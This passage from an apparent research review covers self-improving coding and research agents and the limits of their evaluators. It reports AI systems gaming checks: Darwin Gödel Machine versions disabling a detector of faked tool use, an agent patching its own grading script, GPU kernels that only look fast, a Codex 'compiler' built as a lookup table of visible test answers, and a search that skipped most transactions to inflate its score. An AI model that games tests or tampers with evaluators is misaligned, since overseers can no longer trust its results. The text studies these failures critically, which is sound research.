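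*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on that question, which generated more than 3.1 million programs. The researchers started with a greedy method that always revises the best program so far, then added the parts of OpenEvolve and of another system one at a time. They tested 30 harnesses with four models on three mathematical problems. For each harness, they estimated how often its best of five runs would beat the greedy method's best of five on at least seven of the 12 model-problem pairs.

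The highest figure was 91%, for a harness that usually revises the best program but picks a random earlier one a fifth of the time. Even this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of harnesses tested. The full OpenEvolve design came last, at 3%. All harnesses generated the same number of programs, so OpenEvolve's longer prompts did not reduce its number of attempts.

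Scores halfway through a run predicted final scores well, so Gupta and colleagues also tried choosing the harness during the runs. They started 12 runs with different harnesses and cut them to five, then two, then one as the scores came in. With the same total budget, this approach averaged 85.8%, compared with 84.4% for five full runs of the greedy method and 82.5% for five runs of one harness picked at random.

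A greedy search can also set records. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) had a model with 20 billion weights write 512 revisions of the current best program per round. In under five hours on eight GPUs, the search packed 26 circles better than any published method, though only in the ninth digit. It also beat AlphaEvolve's result on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, but did worse than AlphaEvolve on a problem about sums and differences of sets.

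### The case for evolution

None of these comparisons includes AlphaEvolve, which is closed-source. They use ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve instead, sometimes in altered form. Xu and colleagues' port of ShinkaEvolve uses one model instead of several, detects similar programs more crudely, and must write its own starting program from the same budget. On one problem, writing the starting program took 279,000 tokens, almost half of the total.

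The budgets were also small, and archives may need many rounds before their variety is useful. The ShinkaEvolve port gained another 54 points when its budget doubled. However, there is some evidence against this defense of evolutionary search. Gideoni and colleagues report that, in experiments costing hundreds of dollars each, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*).

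Some ablations do favor evolution. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that a MAP-Elites archive and exchange between islands were important, and that a plain evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full system to reach the same result on circle packing. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a model wrote programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Over 64 proposals per run, evolution kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few. Both studies count programs or evaluations and so ignore that evolution's prompts cost more, but the second again shows sampling leveling off early.

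AlphaEvolve's discoveries are valid even if another method could have found them more efficiently. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it was tested on 54 sizes of matrix multiplication, matching the best known method for 38 and improving on it for 14. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used it to find structures that strengthen proofs about how hard some optimization problems are to solve even approximately. Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 problems, each of which usually took a few hours to set up. It matched the best known result on most and improved on several, though they add that experts could probably have obtained some of the improvements with traditional methods.

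As Gideoni and colleagues point out, a discovery doesn't show that the search behind it was efficient. On the matrix problem, Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve only with reduced versions of itself, so their results don't show whether a chain of refinements with the same models and budget would also have found the 48-multiplication method.

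## Agents that rewrite their own code

In the searches compared so far, a fixed harness prompts a language model to write programs, and those programs play no part in writing the next ones. A coding agent's harness lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. Because the harness is itself a set of files, the agent can edit a copy of itself, and the edited copy can make the next edit. Such a loop could produce what Liu and colleagues call a better improver, provided the edits change the parts of the process that produce the improvements. In every system below, people kept some of those parts fixed.

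### From proof to testing

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes the extreme case, a machine that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that the change is useful under its current goal. This rule also protects the goal, because the machine could not switch to a new one that promises large rewards for nothing without first proving that the switch is useful under the old one. The machine ignores any change whose usefulness is undecidable.

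Nobody knows how to prove that a code change will improve an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests. A tool tuned for one setup may confuse a coding agent in another, even though a testing tool seems obviously useful. The effect also depends on how the model was trained.

An earlier system, which *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) introduced, replaced the proof with a measurement. Its improver is a program that takes a piece of code and a function for scoring it, calls a language model, and returns better code. The improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself:

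I(t) = I(t−1)[û, I(t−1), L].

STOP selects improvers using the meta-utility û, which measures how much an improver raises the scores of solutions to other tasks. Both û and the language model L stay the same throughout. STOP measures only one round of improvement at a time, on the intuition that improvers that do well in one round will also do well over many.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of Zhang and colleagues selects agents by how well they solve programming tasks. The starting agent has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The search runs for 80 rounds, each of which produces one new agent.

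The program first draws a parent from the archive. OpenAI's o1 model then reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and writes a request, in the style of a bug report, for one general improvement. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The child attempts 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, another 50. On the main benchmark, the most promising agents attempt 200 in total. Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, however low its score.

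The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α(i) − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n(i)),

where α(i) is the share of tasks that agent i solves and n(i) is the number of its working children. The first factor favors strong agents and the second favors neglected ones. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%.

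One benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each checked by people for solvability. The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks used in the search, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. The other was Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which includes those 50. About a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark, as the winner's curse would predict.

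The edits were sensible engineering. The agents learned to view files by line range and to replace a single string instead of a whole file. They also learned to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. The lineage of the best agent on SWE-bench included two agents that scored below their parents, at rounds 4 and 56.

### What the archive and the self-editing contributed

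Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of the system. In the first, the starting agent made every edit, so the editor did not improve along with the agents it edited. The second had no archive and always built on the latest working agent. The third, a greedy version, always built the next agent from the best one found so far. SICA, a similar self-editing coding agent from 2025, works roughly this way.

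| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy, best agent is the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without an archive barely improved on the starting agent, but it is a weak baseline. It built on its latest agent even when that agent was worse than the one before, which neither refinement nor a greedy search would do. The version with an archive scored 8 to 10 points higher than the greedy version, which is a fairer comparison.

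The comparison with a fixed editor bears on recursive self-improvement, because evolved agents that are better editors should produce better children. There is some direct evidence that they do. In the full system, 51.3% of the new agents (about 41 of 80) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (about 26) when the starting agent made every edit. But the gap of 10 points on Polyglot amounts to five tasks. The full system's Polyglot result is fairly stable, averaging 40.7% over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues give no such figures for the reduced versions. The comparison also holds the number of rounds equal but not the spending, since a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor.

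Some of the evolved improvements carried over well to other benchmarks and models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the SWE-bench agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. The agent that evolved on Polyglot beat the starting agent by only about one point with either Claude model, and it scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

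The agents could not change the language models, the benchmarks, the rule for choosing parents or the rule for entering the archive. They also had no access to o1, which decided what to improve, or to its instructions, so that step never evolved. The step was also flawed, because o1's prompt for SWE-bench contained the private tests of the failed task. Zhang and colleagues found no memorized answers when they read the logs and the code changes. Keeping the benchmark fixed did not rule out cheating. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that, in a separate experiment, some versions disabled a detector of faked tool use. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a later related system, lets the tests evolve as well.

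### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM favors parents with high scores, on the assumption that an agent that is good at programming tasks is also good at editing itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption. Using the family trees from finished searches, they calculated the correlation between the number the search had used to choose parents and the best score among each agent's descendants. A high score only weakly predicted good descendants. For the DGM, the correlation was 0.29 on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, it was 0.44 and 0.27.

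This might happen for at least two reasons. Solving a bug report and finding a flaw in one's own harness take different skills. A score on a few dozen tasks is also noisy, which by itself lowers any correlation. Wang and colleagues stress the first reason, but their remedy addresses both.

The remedy is a quantity they call clade metaproductivity (CMP). In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and the name of the system honors Julian Huxley's work on the idea. For an agent a in a tree T,

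CMP(T, a) = E[ max U(a′) ],

where U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and the maximum runs over all agents a′ that will belong to a's clade when the search ends. CMP is thus the expected score of the best agent that the search will find among a and its descendants. Wang and colleagues prove that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to imitate the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that looking for proofs costs nothing.

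No search has that knowledge, since CMP depends on descendants that don't exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling the test results of the clade so far:

estimate(a) = successes in the clade / all tests in the clade.

Suppose agent A passes 4 of 10 tests, and its two children pass 14 of 20 and 6 of 10. Pooling these results reduces noise and gives A an estimate of 24/40, or 60%. Agent B passes 6 of 10, but its children pass 5 of 20 and 4 of 10, so its estimate is 15/40, or 37.5%. A search that used only each agent's own score would choose B as a parent, while HGM would favor A.

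The formula gives an average, although the quantity is defined as a maximum. HGM narrows this difference by testing promising agents more often, so that they count for more in the average. It chooses a parent by Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centered near its estimate and picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when the agent's clade has had fewer tests. All the distributions get narrower as the budget runs out, which shifts the search from exploring to exploiting.

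HGM also tests agents one task at a time and can stop testing a child that fails repeatedly. It adds a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests it therefore has about 55 agents with an average of 15 tests each, whereas the DGM gives 60 tests to every agent that passes the first stage.

| Number used to choose parents | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
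|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted columns give more weight to agents whose estimates are based on more tests. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant when they calculated HGM's clade estimate, to keep the comparison from being circular. The clade estimate is the best predictor in every column, though its lead on SWE-bench is small without the weighting. It has an advantage only once an agent has children, because a new agent's clade contains only that agent and the estimate is its own score.

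Better predictions led to slightly better agents. All three systems started from the same agent and had 800 tests each. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 40%, SICA's best agent 50.0%, the DGM's 53.3% and HGM's 56.7%, so HGM beat the DGM by two tasks. HGM had a much larger advantage in computing time. It used 517 CPU-hours and the DGM used 1,231, partly because HGM runs edits and tests in parallel without waiting for either to finish.

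A longer search, with 8,000 tests across the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 related tasks that the search had never used, the agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed harness running the same model. Around two thirds of the gain therefore carried over to new tasks, enough to match SWE-agent. HGM doesn't change the model's weights, the benchmark or its own search rule, and its agents still edit themselves based on advice from a separate diagnosis step.

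### Making the editing procedure editable

It is at least plausible that coding agents get better at editing themselves as they get better at their tasks, because both involve writing code. This isn't plausible for other kinds of work. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, an example from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), need not get any better at changing its own program. A second agent could specialize in making the changes, but its design would then limit the search. If a third agent were added to improve the second, the third agent's design would be the limit.

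A hyperagent combines a task agent and a meta agent in one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. Both start out simple. The task agent makes a single call to a language model. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier test results, the number of rounds left and an instruction to change anything. The rest of the loop comes from the DGM, including the archive and the preference for strong agents with few working children, but without the fixed step in which o1 decides what to improve.

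On Polyglot, hyperagents gained about as much as the DGM. They did better than the DGM at predicting which papers reviewers would accept and at designing reward functions for robots, unless people had adapted the DGM to those tasks. During the search, the meta agents added general features, such as a memory that lasts between rounds and a record of each version's performance.

Those features also helped on a task that was not used in the search. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them produce agents for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred hyperagents produced better graders, and in an ablation nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, not the task agent. This test is close to the comparison Liu and colleagues ask for. It is also stronger evidence than the DGM's ablation that the improver itself got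 better, because in the DGM the same program edits code and solves tasks.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the models, the tests and the rule for choosing parents fixed. In preliminary experiments, they let hyperagents change that rule too. They don't claim that the improvement accelerates.

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system built at Huawei, does something similar within a single search for a better program. One agent decides how many candidates to generate before it next reviews its progress. Between those batches, it can rewrite how it chooses parents, which candidates it keeps, what it remembers and how it diagnoses problems, and it can undo a revision that doesn't help. It cannot change the official evaluator or the total number of attempts. Organon beat competing frameworks on all ten problems of a smaller version of ALE-Bench, and its average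 score was 20.5% higher than EvoX's.

### AIDE²: two loops

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026), from the company Weco AI, reports the most detailed test so far of a loop that improves research agents. It describes AIDE², a system that runs one search inside another.

In the inner loop, a research agent a improves a program for some task t:

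x(i) = a[ x(<i), r_pub(x(<i)) ].

Here x(<i) stands for all the versions so far and r_pub for their public scores, the only ones the agent sees. It writes new versions until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, which covers both its tokens and the cost of running its programs. It then hands in one version of its choice, x̂(t). The system scores this version on private data and averages over the T tasks:

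g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_priv(x̂(t)).

The private grade g measures how well agent a does research under a fixed budget. Agents attempt each task several times to reduce noise.

The outer loop has the same form one level up, with agents in place of programs and the private grade in place of the public score:

a(k) = a_out[ a(<k), g(a(<k)) ].

The outer-loop agent a_out reads the earlier agents and their grades and rewrites the current best one. A fixed rule then decides which agent to build on:

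a*(k) = the agent with the highest g among all those graded so far.

Only the best agent becomes a parent, so the search has no archive in the DGM's sense. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public scores and would have been accepted without the private grade.

In the main run, however, the agent that does the rewriting never changes. That agent is AIDE_human, which Weco's engineers developed over two years and which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The agents under development run on Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash and never edit one another. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the next agent to be edited. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, it is persistent system improvement by a fixed improver. The DGM also has fixed parts, but each of its agents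 edits its own code to produce its successor.

### Seven accepted rewrites

The run lasted eight days and produced 100 agents, counting the first, AIDE₀. AIDE₀ was a simplified version of the AIDE tree search from the previous section. It always worked on its highest-scoring program and put the full search history into its prompts. The tasks came from machine-learning engineering, heuristic algorithm design, and harness engineering.

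In the main run, the system accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE_human scores 0.749 on the same tasks. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites. The seven rewrites in the main run raised the grade by an average of 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues consider rejected rewrites that fell short by 0.004 to 0.007 to be within the noise, so some of the seven may have been accepted by luck, though luck is much less likely to explain the total gain of 0.075.

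The final agent, AIDE₈₅, differs from the first mainly in how it searches and what it puts into its prompts. It sorts its programs by five drafting strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite". It usually picks the strategy that best combines good past results with few trials, and expands the best program of that type. Every five steps, it instead continues the best program overall under a different strategy. Its prompts contain a short summary instead of the full history. By the end of a search, this makes them 7 to 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark, so the same budget allows more attempts. If at least 15% of its programs crash, it adds up to three recent error messages to the prompt.

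The outer-loop agent also proposed several of the methods from earlier sections. A version with islands and crossover scored 0.021 below the best agent at the time, and one that decided between refining and restarting scored 0.078 below. A majority vote over several answers lowered the score by at least 0.031, because the extra calls used money that would have paid for more search steps. Each result comes from one implementation tested at one point in one lineage, so these results are poor evidence against the methods in general.

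Some of the new code has no effect. AIDE₈₅ includes a rule that penalizes a program for its distance from the median of the leaders, to guard against lucky high scores. But the penalty doesn't change the order of the programs, and when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on finished searches, they found that it had never affected a choice.

Another addition in AIDE₈₅ is a patch that affects its evaluation. One task's private scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single one failed, and the patch prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken test instead of exploiting it. But the patch can raise an agent's grade without making it a better researcher, and the published grades don't separate this effect from real improvement. The patch also means that the evaluator was less fixed than the equations suggest. *Harnesses That Improve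 Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, which would have blocked this repair along with any sabotage.

### AIDE² on tasks outside the search

Srikanth and colleagues used four held-out benchmarks. The search had used tasks of the same general kinds as those in ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench (Kaggle competitions) and FML-Bench (machine-learning research problems), but none of the particular tasks. In the fourth, WeatherBench 2, the task is to improve a physics-based weather model, which is unlike anything in the search.

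| Agent | ALE-Bench (points) | MLE-Bench (percentile) | FML-Bench (% improvement) | WeatherBench 2 (skill gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| AIDE_human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

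The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. AIDE₈₅ clearly beats the agent it started from on all four benchmarks, so the search found real improvements. Most of them came early. AIDE₄₇, the product of the first five accepted rewrites, does about as well as AIDE₈₅ on every benchmark except ALE-Bench.

The paper's summary is that AIDE₈₅ matches or exceeds the human-engineered AIDE_human, which may suggest a more one-sided comparison than the results support. On FML-Bench the two are level, and on MLE-Bench they differ by about one standard error. On ALE-Bench AIDE₈₅ is far ahead, but AIDE_human does no better there than AIDE₀, so it is a weak baseline for that kind of task. The weather result rests on a single task with three runs per agent. Both evolved agents found the same family of changes in all three runs, while AIDE₀ and AIDE_human came close in at most one.

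The new harness also helped other models. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in AIDE₈₅, while Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in AIDE₀. The gains were smaller on MLE-Bench, and for Fable 5 they were within one standard error.

### Less reward hacking

Selecting agents by their scores might be expected to produce agents that are good at inflating scores. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues had the agents write faster kernels for graphics chips, a kind of task the search hadn't used. The agents saw only how fast a kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it looked at least 2% faster in isolation but lost more than half of that speedup in training, or crashed there.

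AIDE₀ did this in 21 of 38 combinations of kernel and training program (55%), AIDE₄₇ in 15 (39%), AIDE₈₅ in 12 (32%), and AIDE_human in 15 (39%). Chance alone would seldom produce the drop from AIDE₀ to AIDE₈₅ along the evolved lineage, but AIDE₈₅ had only three fewer cases than AIDE_human. The definition also counts any kernel that works badly in a real program, whether or not it exploits the timing test.

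The grade didn't directly reward this change, and the experiment doesn't identify its cause. One possible cause is a line that AIDE₈₅ adds to every request for code, saying that a private test will score the solution and that the model should prefer approaches that generalize. Selection by the private grade favors keeping such a line, because programs that only look good on the public score lose points on the private one. If that is the explanation, the improvement depends on having a private score that the agent can't see or game.

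### A discovered agent as the improver

Srikanth and colleagues also put an evolved agent in charge of the outer loop, in what they call the ignition test. Both arms of the test started with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to improve. AIDE₄₇ also did the rewriting in one arm, and AIDE_human did it in the other. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps, and the average final grades were 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ rewriting and 0.782 with AIDE_human. The AIDE₄₇ runs got close to their final level after about 20 steps and the AIDE_human runs after about 40, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. More would have been too expensive.

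This is the right kind of test, and it shows that an evolved agent can run the outer loop without obvious harm. It doesn't show whether the lineage got better at improving agents, because AIDE₀ never ran that loop. AIDE₄₇ could be a much better improver than AIDE₀ and still only equal AIDE_human, or it could be no better than either. The models, the acceptance rule and the budget per task stayed fixed in all these runs.

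### Self-editing without task scores

Testing is the main expense in most of these systems. In the DGM, scoring one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so testing some 40 usable agents would account for most of the $22,000. Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, leave the task scores out of the search altogether. Their agent learns from records of its own earlier attempts at self-editing:

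(B(k+1), e(k)) = SelfImprove(B(k); E(k), d).

In each round, an agent reads the records of the previous round, edits a copy of itself to produce a successor, and writes a new record of its reasoning, actions and results. There are two lineages of agents, each with a general instruction. One looks for missing abilities, and the other looks for better ways to change course when a plan fails. Each lineage reads the records of both. The successor always replaces the current agent, whether or not it is better, so the method is a pair of refinement chains without selection and not evolutionary search in the usual sense.

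An agent can find things to fix without being given any tasks. In the sixth round of one search, for example, one of two lineages wrote a tool for searching text and the other wrote a tool for reading long records. In the seventh round, each copied the other's tool from its record. Using the record reader then showed that several short excerpts could still add up to an answer that was too long, and the next round added a limit.

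After ten rounds, Yang and colleagues tested the last agent of each lineage on three benchmarks with two families of models. The two lineages' average score beat the starting agent's in all six settings. With OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, one lineage rose from 43.8% to 55.1%, but the other reached only 44.9%. With DeepSeek's models on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, one lineage gained five points and the other lost almost two. They ran only one search per model family, so it's unclear how often another search would do as well.

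The DeepSeek search cost $4.03. With a larger allowance for each task, one of its agents solved 73 of the 89 command-line tasks, as many as OpenAI's Codex harness solved with the same model. SelfSearch also roughly matched two searches that did use task scores and cost between $7.53 and $12.35. But those searches chose among their agents by their results on ten tasks, where a single score has a standard error of more than 12 points. The comparison therefore shows that SelfSearch can match searches with very noisy selection, but it doesn't show that a loop can do without good tests.

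The agents could edit their entire repository, but not the model, its weights, the program that passes messages between the model and tools, the spending limits or the recording of episodes. Yang and colleagues also refined the instructions over several pilot searches by reading what the agents did, which supplied guidance that would otherwise have come from the scores.

To test whether the evolving editor mattered, they repeated the search with the starting agent making every edit, as in the DGM's ablation. On 120 SWE-bench tasks, average success fell from 86.7% to 83.8% with DeepSeek's models and from 76.2% to 74.6% with OpenAI's, a difference of two to four tasks. Success also fell in the DGM's ablation, but by much more. Task scores may not capture all of the editors' gains. For example, the record reader helped in several rounds of self-editing but went unused on all 269 test tasks.

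## What a score fails to measure: ceilings, exploits and tests that evolve

An evolutionary loop keeps whatever raises the score, so it can't select for a quality that the score doesn't measure. Larger tests reduce random error, but they don't change what the evaluator measures. Once most candidates get top marks from a fixed evaluator, its scores no longer show which are better, and the search stalls. A long search may also find a way to score well without doing the task.

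### When every candidate passes

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran into the first problem in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, when they evolved agents that write scientific papers. In one experiment, the same AI reviewer decided throughout the search which papers to accept. By the end it accepted all 75 papers in the set used for selection, so a better writer could no longer score higher. The reviewer judged only 78% of human-written papers correctly, so its approval didn't mean that all 75 were good.

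A better search method doesn't raise this kind of ceiling. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) used 36,864 paired runs to test an agent that repairs small logical programs. When the agent was shown the inputs on which its last attempt had failed, it made fewer calls to the verifier but solved exactly the same tasks. It reached a new target only after its permissions changed, and Lu proved that no program allowed under the old permissions could have reached that target.

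### From proof checkers to self-assessment

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank the signals that a loop can use to judge improvement. They call the ranking the verification hierarchy.

| Signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers, type systems | Available for few tasks |
| Execution feedback | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | A program can pass and still be wrong |
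| Learned judges | Reward models, language models that grade answers | Limited by the judge's own competence |
| Self-assessment | A model's confidence, or agreement among its own answers | The easiest to game |

Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement is strongest where the signal is strongest. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use the two strongest kinds of signal, while models that critique their own reasoning without outside feedback often fail to improve it. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". The pattern also doesn't isolate the effect of the signal, since the strongest verifiers exist for mathematics and programming, where language models may do well for other reasons.

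The survey also cites a more direct test, the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers critiqued and revised their own answers for ten rounds. Without outside feedback, informational change fell by 55% over the rounds. A single verification step in the third round made it rise again, which suggests that the models still had errors to fix but lacked the information to fix them. The decline alone would be weak evidence of this, since a good answer also needs fewer changes.

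A signal's rank also depends on who controls it. Tests normally count as execution feedback, but when an agent writes its own tests, passing them is closer to self-assessment. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) therefore measures the gap between an agent's score on its own tests and its performance on an evaluation it can't see.

Learned judges can fail without anyone noticing. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform where a language model scored the diversity of training data before each update to another model's weights. It was instructed to reward a wide range of tasks and to penalize datasets dominated by a few. The judge ignored half of these instructions, but its operators assumed it worked because it always returned a score. The paper recommends removing the property a judge is supposed to measure and checking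 whether the score changes.

Formal verification also has a theoretical limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can accept every real improvement to an agent and reject everything else. If such a program V existed, someone could write a new agent that first runs V on itself. The new agent would then behave exactly like the current one if V accepts it, and like a better one if V rejects it, so V would be wrong either way. A verifier can still be useful, because it can avoid accepting false improvements if it also rejects some real ones.

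### One transaction out of 100

An evaluator that doesn't require formal proof may have a gap that only a long search finds. In their comparison of three evolutionary systems, Oved and colleagues found one in a task where the goal was to find the fastest order in which to run a set of transactions. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the whole schedule takes. Each program had to schedule three sets of 100 transactions. The evaluator checked that each schedule validly ordered the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all 100.

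| System | Best score in 40 runs | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each set and skipped the other 99, which gave it about four times the score of any earlier result. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this exploit. OpenEvolve's program skipped only about 45 transactions from one set and completed the other two sets. This is harder to detect because it raised the score to only 13% above that of EvoX's valid program.

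The exploit also distorts the averages. AdaEvolve had the highest average score per run, 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both runs that used the exploit scored about 21,000, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, the lowest of the three. Someone who ran AdaEvolve three times would have had about a 15% chance of seeing the exploit. More runs therefore make it more likely that the top-scoring program uses an exploit, though they also make the flaw in the evaluator easier to find. A check for missing transactions would fix this flaw.

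An agent that can edit code may also tamper with the check itself. This happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Sakana AI caught the tampering by reading the stored lineage of changes.

### SpecBench: features that work only one at a time

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far a visible test score can overstate the quality of a program. They work at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE². Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, separate visible tests might cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a held-out test does all three in one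 query. The reward hacking gap is

Δ = s(visible) − s(held-out),

where s is the share of tests that a program passes. For every task, the researchers have a reference program that passes both sets.

In about 2,000 runs with three coding agents and three search methods, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on held-out tests varied much more. Anthropic's Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points between visible and held-out scores under every search method. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, but none reached zero. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

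The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, also rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although the paper's abstract presents this as a trend in the gap as a whole. Code size predicts even this level only roughly, with an R² of 0.21. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

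In one run, OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method, AIDE, chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

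Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues count such cases in their reward hacking gap, though they accept that the agent wasn't trying to cheat. Combined features are also harder to get right, so a program written in good faith but left unfinished would have a gap too.

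An experiment with richer visible tests suggests that both causes matter. When the researchers added tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. More tests help when the agent could have done the work but the original tests didn't reward it. Whatever causes the gap, a loop that selects on the visible score doesn't favor a program that works over one that merely scores as well.

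### Why finite tests invite reward hacking

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that better engineering can't fully solve this problem. Their main result starts from four premises:

- The quality of a piece of work has several dimensions, such as speed, accuracy and readability.
- The evaluator measures only some of them.
- The agent responds to the evaluator. If it didn't, training it with scores would be pointless.
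- The agent has limited effort to divide among the dimensions.

The argument adapts a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort toward tasks their employer can measure. Let w(i) be the true value of dimension i, and r(i) its weight in the score. Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if the dimensions had the values

λ r(i) + (1 − λ) w(i) for measured dimensions, and
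(1 − λ) w(i) for unmeasured ones,

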